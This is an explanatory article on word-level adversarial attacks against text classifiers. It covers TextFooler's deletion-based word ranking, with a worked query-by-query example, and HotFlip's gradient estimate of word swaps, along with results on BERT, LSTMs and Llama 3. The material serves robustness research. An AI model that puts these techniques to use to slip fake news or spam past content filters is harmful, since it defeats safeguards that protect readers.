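# Word-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers: ranking words by gradient or by leave-one-out queries, then substituting them

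## What is a word-level attack, and what can the attacker see?

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or sport or business for news items. A word-level adversarial attack replaces a few words of a text so that the classifier changes its prediction, while a human reader would still choose the original class. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rates the line as negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaces "perfect". The altered line is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

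NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), attacks on neural networks for text began in 2017, when Jia and Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding sentences to the ends of paragraphs. Researchers use these attacks to find out how fragile a model is, and sometimes train the model on the altered texts to make it less fragile.

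### From words to class probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so words must first be converted to numbers. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015) describes the usual method. Each word in the vocabulary has a position in a list, and its one-hot vector is as long as that list, with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. All words are equally far apart in this coding, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "thinking".

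The network then multiplies the one-hot vector by an embedding matrix, a table with one row per word, to pick out that word's row. This row is the word's embedding, which typically had between 50 and a few hundred numbers when Goldberg wrote. Training sets these numbers along with the network's other parameters, and words that offer similar clues can end up with similar embeddings.

The later layers turn the sequence of embeddings into one score $q$ per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

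$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(q_y)}{\sum_m \exp(q_m)}$$

If a review scores 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", softmax converts those scores to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The whole computation from words to probabilities is called a forward pass.

Training also needs a number that measures how wrong the model is, called the loss. A common choice, used by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the review above is positive, the loss is 0.20. If the model had given "positive" a probability of only 0.30, the loss would be 1.20.

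A backward pass works back from the loss through the layers, computing how fast the loss would change if each number along the way changed a little. These rates make up the gradient. A developer uses the rates for the parameters to adjust the parameters and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the rates for the embeddings to look for a change of input that raises the loss. One of the models attacked in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, with 200 numbers per embedding. For a twenty-word review, the gradient with respect to its embeddings holds 4,000 numbers, 200 for each word, and a single backward pass computes them all.

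### Why the recipe for images breaks down on text

Attackers of image classifiers can use the gradient almost as it comes. An image is already a grid of numbers, and any pixel can become a shade lighter or darker. The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

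$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters, $x$ the image and $y$ its correct label. In the paper's best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered image looks the same as the original, but the network classifies it differently.

The same arithmetic works on embeddings. Sato and colleagues write the shift for the word at position $t$ as $\epsilon g^{(t)} / \lVert g \rVert$, where $g^{(t)}$ is that word's part of the gradient and $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of the whole gradient. But the result is no longer a text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in the embedding space, and a shifted vector almost always lands between them. Sato and colleagues point out that the researchers who first applied such shifts to text offered them only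 as a training aid, not as a defence against real attackers.

The attacker can replace the shifted vector with the nearest word, but this can fail. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes an attempt of this kind in which the nearest usable word may be far from the original, and so probably means something else. If the shift is very small, the nearest word is the original itself. Using one-hot vectors doesn't solve the problem, because a vector with 0.97 at "good" and 0.03 at "fine" doesn't represent a word.

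Sato and colleagues allowed shifts only in directions that lead from the current word towards other existing words, so that a person can read each shift as a move towards a particular substitution. White-box attacks such as HotFlip go further and use the gradient to score whole-word swaps.

An image attacker can change a pixel by one part in 255 without anyone seeing it, but readers do see a changed word. Even a small edit to text can also change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting one negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. An attacker therefore needs a separate check that even a valid swap has preserved the meaning.

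### White-box, score-based and hard-label access

Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In papers on text attacks, the term usually covers any attacker who has the model's parameters, since those are enough to compute the gradient with a backward pass. Such attackers include a company testing its own classifier and anyone attacking a model whose parameters are public.

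A black-box attacker can only send texts to the classifier and read its replies. Each text sent is a query and requires one forward pass. With score-based access, which many papers call soft-label, the reply contains the class probabilities. With hard-label access, which NIST calls "decision-based", the reply contains only the predicted label.

Suppose that deleting one word from a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70. The score-based attacker learns that the word strongly affects the prediction. The hard-label attacker sees "positive" both times, so they learn almost nothing and must find a text that the classifier labels differently before its replies become informative.

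Much of the literature assumes the easier case, in which the attacker can see the classifier's output scores. *SEP-Attack* (2026) cites TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, as an example of a method that needs them. But most real-world services do not return confidence scores, according to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). These services also charge for queries, and sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. A success rate measured with scores and unlimited queries is therefore a rather poor guide to the risk for a commercial service that returns only labels.

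The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full white-box access, and send the result to the real victim, hoping that both models make the same mistake. The attack on the substitute doesn't need the victim's replies. NIST treats such transfer attacks as a separate method, and some versions never query the victim even while building the substitute.

### The four parts of an attack

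Attacks on text are hard to compare because they differ in many details at once. To make comparison easier, Morris and colleagues' paper TextAttack splits every attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Their software library of the same name assembles attacks from these parts.

The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack on "Perfect performance by the actor" succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than "positive", while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference in terms of the loss. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss on the true label, and a targeted attacker tries to lower it on the chosen label. The two goals are the same when there are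 only two classes.

The transformation generates altered texts. It might swap a word for one with a nearby embedding or for a thesaurus entry, such as "spotless" for "perfect". A word's possible replacements form its candidate set. Constraints then reject altered texts that stray too far from the original. One common constraint requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. Another runs both texts through a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and requires the two vectors to be similar enough. The search method determines which words to change, in what order, and which candidates to keep.

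Transformation and constraints together fix the search space, which Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define as every altered text that the transformation can produce and that passes all the constraints:

$$S(x) = \{\, T(x) \mid C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ for every constraint } j \,\}$$

Here $T(x)$ is an altered version of the text $x$, and $C_j$ is true if that version passes constraint $j$. The search method may explore only this set.

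The size of the set of allowed substitutions greatly affects measured success. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search (try every allowed single-word change, keep the best, repeat) against the same model on the same restaurant and business reviews. It succeeded on 39.5% of texts when substitutes came from word embeddings and had to pass a word-similarity test, and on 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a database of word meanings, without that test. A paper that introduces a new search method and also loosens the constraints can therefore report a large gain that comes entirely from the looser constraints. For this reason, the current documentation of TextAttack, which covers 24 published attacks, advises against comparing them without modification.

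### Why nobody tries every combination

With a fixed list of substitutes, the attacker could in principle test every altered text and pick the best. Counting them shows why this fails. If each of $W$ words has $T$ substitutes, each position offers $T+1$ options, because the original word may also stay. The options multiply across positions, and one of the resulting texts is the unaltered original, so the number of altered texts is

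$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

Three words with two substitutes each give 26 altered versions of a text. A twenty-word review with ten substitutes per word gives about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$, and testing them all at a million queries per second would take about 21 million years.

Constraints reduce this number, but it can remain large. Letting the attacker change at most three of the twenty words still leaves 1,159,200 altered texts to query for one sentence. Changing exactly one word leaves only 200. Practical attacks stay near that lower figure by using heuristics, rules of thumb that examine a small part of the search space and may miss a solution that exists. Yoo and colleagues estimate that ranking the words first and then substituting in that order takes roughly $W \times T$ queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text.

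### The usual datasets and measures

Many papers use the same few English datasets. Jin and colleagues report the average lengths below, and the last column gives the result of the formula with ten substitutes per word.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 8 | $2.1 \times 10^{8}$ |
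| MR | Single sentences from film reviews: positive or negative | 20 | $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| AG's News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 | $6.0 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses: positive or negative | 152 | $2.0 \times 10^{158}$ |
| IMDB | Full film reviews: positive or negative | 215 | $7.9 \times 10^{223}$ |

The victim model is often BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers train further for each task. Papers usually also attack older LSTMs and convolutional networks for comparison.

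Papers report the outcome in two ways that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack flips. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so mistakes the model made without the attack also lower it. On MR, Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is a success rate of about 87% on the texts BERT originally classified correctly.

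Attacks are also measured by the share of words they change and the number of queries they use. In that experiment, the attack changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a twenty-word sentence, and used 166 queries per text. On IMDB, it changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per text. The lower percentage still means about thirteen replacements in a 215-word review, so percentages from short and long texts do not compare well. Query counts are a proxy for running time, since forward passes through the victim model usually take up most of it.

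All the success figures depend on the assumption, which Yoo and colleagues state explicitly, that the altered text keeps its original label. If an attack changed "perfect" to "dreadful" and no constraint caught the swap, the classifier's answer would flip and the attack would count as a success, even though the classifier had labeled the new sentence correctly.

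## How does a rank-then-substitute attack work from start to finish?

A rank-then-substitute attack first orders the words of a text by their estimated influence on the prediction, called the word importance ranking. It then goes down the list, replacing one word at a time, until the classifier's prediction changes or the list runs out. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019. *destroR* (2025), which attacks classifiers of Bangla text, calls TextFooler a standard baseline. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses it to test a detector of altered texts, and *DecisionRobust* (2026) uses it to benchmark decision models.

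### Where the design came from

*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) describes an early version. Their program removed each word in turn and measured how much the class probability changed. This took too long for texts of several paragraphs, so they estimated each word's contribution from the gradient instead. The program then edited the words one at a time, starting with the highest contribution, until the label changed.

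The edits were more varied than those of later attacks. If a high-scoring word was an adverb, the program deleted it. For any other word, it considered synonyms, typing errors that happen to be real words ("god" for "good"), and words typical of the opposite class within one film genre. "Hilarious", for example, is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film. If the best candidate for an adjective was an adverb, the program inserted it before the adjective. Otherwise, it replaced the original word with the candidate. A genre word had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced.

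In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) adapted the two stages for attackers who can only query the model. Their method, DeepWordBug, scores every word from the classifier's outputs and then misspells the top-ranked ones, turning "artist" into "artsit" or "computer" into "compter". The classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so one wrong letter could remove that word's information from the model's input. DeepWordBug doesn't compare alternative misspellings, so the number of queries is at most proportional to the length of the text.

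DeepWordBug lowered an LSTM's accuracy on AG's News from about 90% to about 25% with up to 30 character edits per text. That is a large budget, because each edit misspelled a different word and the news items averaged about 41 words. The attack could therefore misspell roughly three-quarters of an item.

Jin and colleagues objected that misspelling, inserting and removing words all produce unnatural sentences. Their attack, TextFooler, keeps the two stages but allows only whole-word replacements that pass several filters.

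### Stage one: scoring the words by deletion

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "the acting is superb and funny" a 0.95 probability of being positive (all probabilities here are invented). TextFooler deletes each word in turn and sends the shortened sentence to the classifier. Without "superb" the probability is 0.60, without "funny" it is 0.75, and without "acting" it is 0.93. A word's importance score is the drop in probability that its deletion causes, so "superb" scores 0.35, "funny" 0.20 and "acting" 0.02.

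The full definition has a second case, for deletions that change the predicted label:

$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the label stays } Y \\[4pt] \big[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big] + \big[F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big] & \text{if the label becomes } \bar Y \end{cases}$$

Here $X$ is the text, $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$, and $F_Y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $Y$. If deleting $w_i$ changes the predicted label, the score also includes the increase in the new label's probability.

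With only two classes, this extra term never changes the order. The two probabilities add up to 1, so one class gains whatever the other loses, and the extra term doubles the score. If deleting "superb" had lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.40, the score would have been 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. But a deletion that takes the probability below 0.5 causes a bigger drop than any deletion that leaves it above 0.5, so the word would rank higher even without the extra term.

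The extra term can change the ranking when there are three or more classes. Suppose a classifier rates a news item 0.60 sport, 0.30 business and 0.10 across two other topics. Deleting word A lowers "sport" to 0.35, but no other topic overtakes it, so A scores 0.25. Deleting word B lowers "sport" only to 0.40, but raises "business" to 0.50 and flips the label. B scores 0.40, the 0.20 drop in "sport" plus the 0.20 gain in "business", so it ranks above A. Samanta and Mehta's similar rule adds the new label's whole probability rather than its gain.

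After sorting the words, TextFooler removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would tend to break the grammar. The stop-word list in TextAttack's version of the attack also contains "not", "no" and "never", which prevents the attack from reversing a sentence's meaning by replacing its negation. The published algorithm applies this filter after scoring, so the attacker queries the classifier to score "the", "is" and "and" and then discards the results. The list for the example sentence is now "superb", "funny", "acting".

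The paper scores a word by deleting it, but a GitHub user noticed that the released code replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. According to a reply to that user, a test of both versions found no obvious difference.

### Stage two: choosing the replacements

TextFooler starts with "superb" and looks for candidates in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It keeps the nearest words whose similarity to the original is above 0.7, up to a maximum of 50. Jin and colleagues chose both numbers by trial. A larger set or a lower threshold would give more varied candidates, but would also allow words further in meaning from the original.

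Two filters then shorten the list. The first keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to check that the sentence still resembles the previous version. Both filters run on the attacker's own computer without querying the victim model. The attacker sends the model only the candidates that pass both.

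If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and the attack ends. Even a narrow flip is enough, so the attack can choose among these candidates to preserve meaning. If none flips the label, TextFooler substitutes the candidate that most lowers the probability of the original label, or leaves the word unchanged if no candidate lowers it. It then moves to the next word on the list.

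In the example, three candidates for "superb" pass the filters. "Excellent" gives 0.92, "magnificent" 0.81 and "splendid" 0.70. None flips the label, so the attack keeps "splendid", which gives the lowest score. Two candidates for "funny" pass, and the attack tries them in the altered sentence. "Amusing" gives 0.58, and "comical" gives 0.46, which makes the prediction negative.

| Query | Text sent to the classifier | P(positive) |
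|---|---|---|
| 1 | the acting is superb and funny | 0.95 |
| 2–4 | the sentence without "the", "is" or "and" | discarded |
| 5 | the is superb and funny | 0.93 |
| 6 | the acting is and funny | 0.60 |
| 7 | the acting is superb and | 0.75 |
| 8 | the acting is excellent and funny | 0.92 |
| 9 | the acting is magnificent and funny | 0.81 |
| 10 | the acting is splendid and funny | 0.70 |
| 11 | the acting is splendid and amusing | 0.58 |
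| 12 | the acting is splendid and comical | 0.46 |

The attack succeeds after 12 queries, having changed two of the six words. A reader would probably still take the sentence as praise, but calling acting "comical" could also be an insult, and the filters don't test for that directly.

TextFooler ranks the words once, from the original sentence, and never updates the ranking. "Funny" scored 0.20 while "superb" was still in the sentence. After "splendid" replaced "superb", changing "funny" to "comical" lowered the probability by 0.24, more than deleting "funny" had at the start. In this case the right word was still next in the old ranking, but in a longer text the order of the remaining words could change after each replacement. Scoring the other five words again after the first swap would have taken five more queries. TextFooler also visits each word only once, so it can't go back and try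 "magnificent" again after changing "funny". *SEP-Attack* criticises both the fixed ranking and the single visit to each word.

### Where the released code departs from the paper

The details of the filters affect the results. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers, who rebuilt the attack for their library, found from the released code and some tests that it was 0.5. The lower threshold allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between two word vectors, instead of about 46. Someone who follows the paper exactly will get smaller candidate sets and probably a lower success rate.

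In TextAttack's version, the part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This may explain an error that Jin and colleagues list, in which "a man with headphones is biking" became "a man with headphones is motorcycle". They attribute the error to "biking" being either a noun or a verb.

The sentence filter's similarity score is meant to be $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. The original code left out the division by $\pi$, so its threshold of 0.5 allowed angles of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. This is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.84 on the correct scale, so the filter is much stricter than it would be with a correctly computed threshold of 0.5.

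TextAttack's version is looser in other ways, though. It compares only a 15-word window of the text and skips the check for shorter texts, so it would not have checked the six-word example sentence. It also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the source text. The paper's pseudocode does the same, although its prose describes a comparison with the source text. A long review can therefore pass the check at every replacement even as small changes in meaning add up.

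Jin and colleagues measured the sentence filter's effect by removing it. BERT's accuracy on MR under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131 because the attack found a working replacement sooner. But the replacements were worse. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the filter and with "mise" when it didn't.

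Removing the filter made little difference on SNLI, where accuracy after the attack went from 4.0% to 3.6% and the similarity score from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues suggest that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning when texts have fewer than twenty words. But SNLI texts average eight words, so if the original code also skipped short texts, the filter would rarely have run on them.

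### How many queries the attack needs

Let $W$ be the number of words in the text and $T$ the number of candidates per word that reach the victim model. The attack needs one query for the original text and $W$ for the deletions. In the worst case it then goes through the whole list and tries $T$ candidates for every word, so the total is at most

$$1 + W + W \times T$$

For a fixed number of candidates, doubling the length of the text roughly doubles this number.

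Full greedy search skips the ranking and tries every candidate for every unchanged word in each round. The first round takes $W \times T$ queries, the second $(W-1) \times T$, and so on. If it has to change every word, the total is

$$1 + T\big(W + (W-1) + \dots + 1\big) = 1 + \frac{T\,W(W+1)}{2}$$

This grows with the square of the length, which is why Yoo and colleagues give the cost as of order $W^2 \times T$.

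Most attacks stop well before the worst case. Suppose each word has ten candidates and the attack has to change three words of a twenty-word sentence. The ranked attack needs 1 + 20 + 30 = 51 queries if the first three words on its list are enough, while greedy search needs 1 + 200 + 190 + 180 = 571. For thirteen changes in a 215-word review, the ranked attack needs 346 queries and greedy search needs 27,171.

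Ranking doesn't reduce the number of queries for very short texts with few candidates. If "acting" has no candidates, the example sentence has only eleven altered versions, so an attacker could test all of them and the original in 12 queries, as many as TextFooler used. Greedy search would need eight if it chose "splendid" first, because it doesn't use queries to test deletions.

In Yoo and colleagues' experiments on BERT under the strictest limits on synonyms, ranking by deletion also used more queries than greedy search on short texts and fewer on long ones. On SNLI, greedy search used 7 queries per successful attack and ranking used 22. On the much longer Yelp reviews, greedy search used 810 and ranking used 189. However, the ranked attack succeeded on only 33.7% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 39.5% for greedy search.

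When each word has few candidate substitutes, ranking can take a large share of the attack's queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tested a two-stage attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. Against Llama 3, a language model from Meta, it succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews, with an average of 430 queries per success. The reviews average 215 words, so scoring every word once accounts for about half of those queries.

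Some attackers therefore try to rank the words without querying the victim model. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate model on similar texts and uses it to score the words, so that all the queries to the victim can be used to test replacements.

### What TextFooler achieved in 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked up to 1,000 test texts per dataset. The table gives their results for the strongest model they attacked, the standard BERT model of the time, which has 110 million parameters. Besides the datasets already described, the table includes Fake, a collection of real and fake news articles, and MultiNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but more varied texts.

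| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
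| Fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On IMDB, the attack changed BERT's prediction for about 85% of the reviews it had classified correctly. The older networks did even worse. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, and the convolutional network's fell from 89.2% to zero with only 3.5% of the words changed. Attacking BERT also took more queries, 1,134 per review compared with 524 for the convolutional network.

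The query counts grow roughly in line with text length, as the derivation predicts. Ranking the words of a 215-word IMDB review takes about 216 of the 1,134 queries. That leaves around 918 for about thirteen replaced words, or 70 per word. Each word has at most 50 candidates, so the attack probably also used many queries on words it tried to replace but left unchanged.

Accuracy stayed highest on the fake news dataset. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real articles as fake, but much harder to make it label fake articles as real. Averaging the two hides this difference, which matters because someone trying to get fake news past a filter needs fake articles to be labeled as real.

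TextFooler also did better than earlier attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, it succeeded on 99.7% of texts and changed 5.1% of the words. A genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best of them, succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. But Yoo and colleagues point out that the two attacks used different constraints. TextFooler filtered its texts with a sentence encoder, while Alzantot and colleagues used a language model.

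Much of TextFooler's success against BERT also comes from its looser constraints. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on MR using the same kind of deletion ranking and synonyms from the same type of embeddings, but they required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and applied a stricter check on the whole text. Their attack succeeded on 17.0% of the sentences, compared with about 87% for TextFooler.

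## How does a white-box attacker use gradients?

An attacker who can read the model's parameters gets a gradient vector for every word of a text from a single backward pass. Attacks use these vectors in two ways, and papers often call both "gradient-based". HotFlip uses them to score each possible swap of one word for another, so one calculation picks both the word to change and its replacement. Other attacks use only the length of each vector to rank the words, and find replacements separately, for example in a list of synonyms.

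### Matching signs to a dictionary

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack used the model's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each input number changes. The Jacobian is closely related to the loss gradient, but it measures changes in the class scores instead of the loss.

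For any one word, the Jacobian contains 128 rates for the predicted class. If a rate is positive, lowering that number in the embedding lowers the class's score, and if it is negative, raising the number does so. The attack ignored the sizes of the rates and kept only their signs. It then searched the dictionary $D$ for the word whose embedding $z$ best fitted the pattern:

$$\arg\min_{z \in D} \; \lVert \mathrm{sign}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sign}(J_i) \rVert$$

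Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the current word and $J_i$ its 128 rates. In a perfect match, every number in the embedding moves in the direction that lowers the score. The program swapped the word, checked the prediction, and repeated this with other words until the label changed.

This worked on all 2,000 reviews, after an average of 9.18 replacements in reviews of about 71 words. But the model had been trained on these reviews, and its accuracy on new ones was only 78%. The attack also had no constraints, so it turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". It didn't rank words by importance either. The published algorithm has a step that selects a word, but doesn't specify how to choose it.

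### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) replaced the sign matching with an estimate of how much each possible swap would raise the loss. They designed the estimate for swapping single characters, which they called flips, but the derivation is the same for words.

Each word of the text enters the model as a one-hot vector. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ changes two entries of that vector: the entry for $a$ goes from 1 to 0, and the entry for $b$ goes from 0 to 1. The whole swap is therefore a vector $v_{ib}$ with $-1$ in one place, $+1$ in another, and 0 everywhere else in the text. For a small change to the input, the change in the loss $J$ is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change:

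$$J(x + v_{ib}) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J \cdot v_{ib} \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every possible replacement, and picks the largest. The gradient contains a rate for $b$ even though $b$ isn't in the text, because the embedding matrix has a row for every word in the vocabulary. The backward pass can therefore give a rate for every entry, including those that are currently 0.

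The same estimate has a simpler form in terms of embeddings. Raising the entry for $b$ a little adds a little of $b$'s embedding $e_b$ to the vector at position $i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to that vector, the rate for $b$ is $g_i \cdot e_b$, and the rate for $a$ is $g_i \cdot e_a$. Subtracting them gives

$$\Delta J \;\approx\; g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

This is the dot product of the gradient and the shift from the old embedding to the new one. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the old word is at (1, 0.5), and the gradient there is (2, −1). The old word's dot product with the gradient is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

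| Candidate embedding | Shift from the old word | Product with the gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | (−0.5, −0.3) | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| (1.2, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.4) | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| (1.5, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.4) | 2.1 | 0.6 |

HotFlip would choose (1.2, 0.1). If the loss on the original text is 0.20, the estimated new loss is 1.00, so the probability of the correct class would fall from 0.82 to 0.37. Swapping in (0.5, 0.2) would make the classifier more confident in the correct class.

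The sign-matching rule would also pick (1.2, 0.1) here, because its first number goes up and its second goes down, matching the gradient's signs. But the rule couldn't separate the other two candidates, which each match one sign out of two, even though one should raise the loss by 0.6 and the other should lower it by 0.7. Roth and colleagues prefer this product to cosine similarity because the size of the shift also matters, and cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors.

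Scoring every swap this way takes little compute. A twenty-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000 words give about a million possible swaps, and testing them exactly would take about a million forward passes. The estimate needs one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the embedding matrix by the gradients. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used the embedding form to attack translation systems in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They found that this multiplication takes no more compute than the step in which the translation model scores its output words.

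Michel and colleagues also found that their attacks improved when they replaced each component of the gradient with its sign. Unlike the sign matching of 2016, this method still accounts for how far each candidate moves the embedding. In the example, the gradient becomes (1, −1) and the three estimates become −0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which leaves their order unchanged.

The old word's product, 1.5 in the example, is the same for every candidate at that position, so an attacker needs to subtract it only when comparing swaps across positions. TextAttack's version of HotFlip subtracts it at each position, then sorts all the pairs of position and replacement in a single list.

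### What the estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear around the original text, so that the slope at the old word still holds at the new one, and that the rest of the text stays fixed. Roth and colleagues take both assumptions from *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019).

The full expansion of the loss shows what the linearity assumption leaves out. For a shift $\delta = e_b - e_a$,

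$$J(e_a + \delta) = J(e_a) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$, the Hessian, records how fast the gradient itself changes. Suppose that the term with $H$ is −0.5 for candidate (1.2, 0.1) and 0.2 for (1.5, 0.9). If the later terms are negligible, the true increases in loss are 0.3 and 0.8, so HotFlip has picked the worse of the two. Halving a shift halves the linear term but divides the next term by four, so the estimate is more reliable for words with nearby embeddings. Michel and colleagues give this as one reason for limiting replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbours. The other is that neighbours are more likely to have a related meaning.

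*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* found that adding the Hessian term when explaining image classifiers' decisions made little difference for most images. This is weak evidence about text, because a text attacker can't take an arbitrarily small step.

The assumption about the rest of the text matters when an attack changes several words. A gradient computed for "funny" in a sentence that also contains "superb" may be wrong after the attacker replaces "superb". Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but that the search usually finds an altered text that fools the classifier anyway. The attack only needs a swap good enough to change the label, even if the vocabulary contains a better one.

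### Making several changes

HotFlip reduces the problem of outdated gradients by computing a new gradient after each change. It combines the changes with a beam search, which works like greedy search but keeps the best $b$ altered texts in each round instead of only one. The program computes a gradient for each text in the beam, estimates every further swap, and keeps the $b$ best results for the next round. The score of a sequence of three changes is the sum of three estimates, each made on the text as it stood just before that change:

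$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \nabla_x J(x_{k-1}) \cdot v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the vector for the $k$-th change, $x_0$ is the original text, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the texts after one and two changes.

With a beam of $b$ texts, HotFlip takes at most $b$ forward and $b$ backward passes per round, so $r$ rounds take $O(br)$ of each. An exact search would run the model on every possible change to every text in the beam, which takes $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes for $L$ positions and $|V|$ possible symbols. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, a beam of ten and ten changes, HotFlip needs about 100 passes of each kind, and the exact search needs 1.4 million forward passes.

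Gradients save much less computation when constraints have already cut the number of candidates. For two changes to a twenty-word review with a beam of ten, scoring every substitution exactly takes 20 million forward passes with a 50,000-word vocabulary, but 4,000 with ten synonyms per word. HotFlip still needs only 20 forward and 20 backward passes, but an attacker willing to wait for 4,000 forward passes could do without the gradient.

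HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. An insertion shifts the word's later characters one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of flips and adds up their estimates. Longer series tend to have larger totals, so it divides the total for $N$ flips by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector that represents them.

### HotFlip's results on characters and on words

Ebrahimi and colleagues first used news items from AG's News to attack a network that builds each word's representation from its letters. The attack used a beam width of ten and could change up to 10% of the characters. Every altered word had to fall outside the model's vocabulary so that it wouldn't turn into a different real word. Sometimes one letter was enough, as when changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about Soweto moved the prediction from "world", at 57% confidence, to "science or technology", at 95%.

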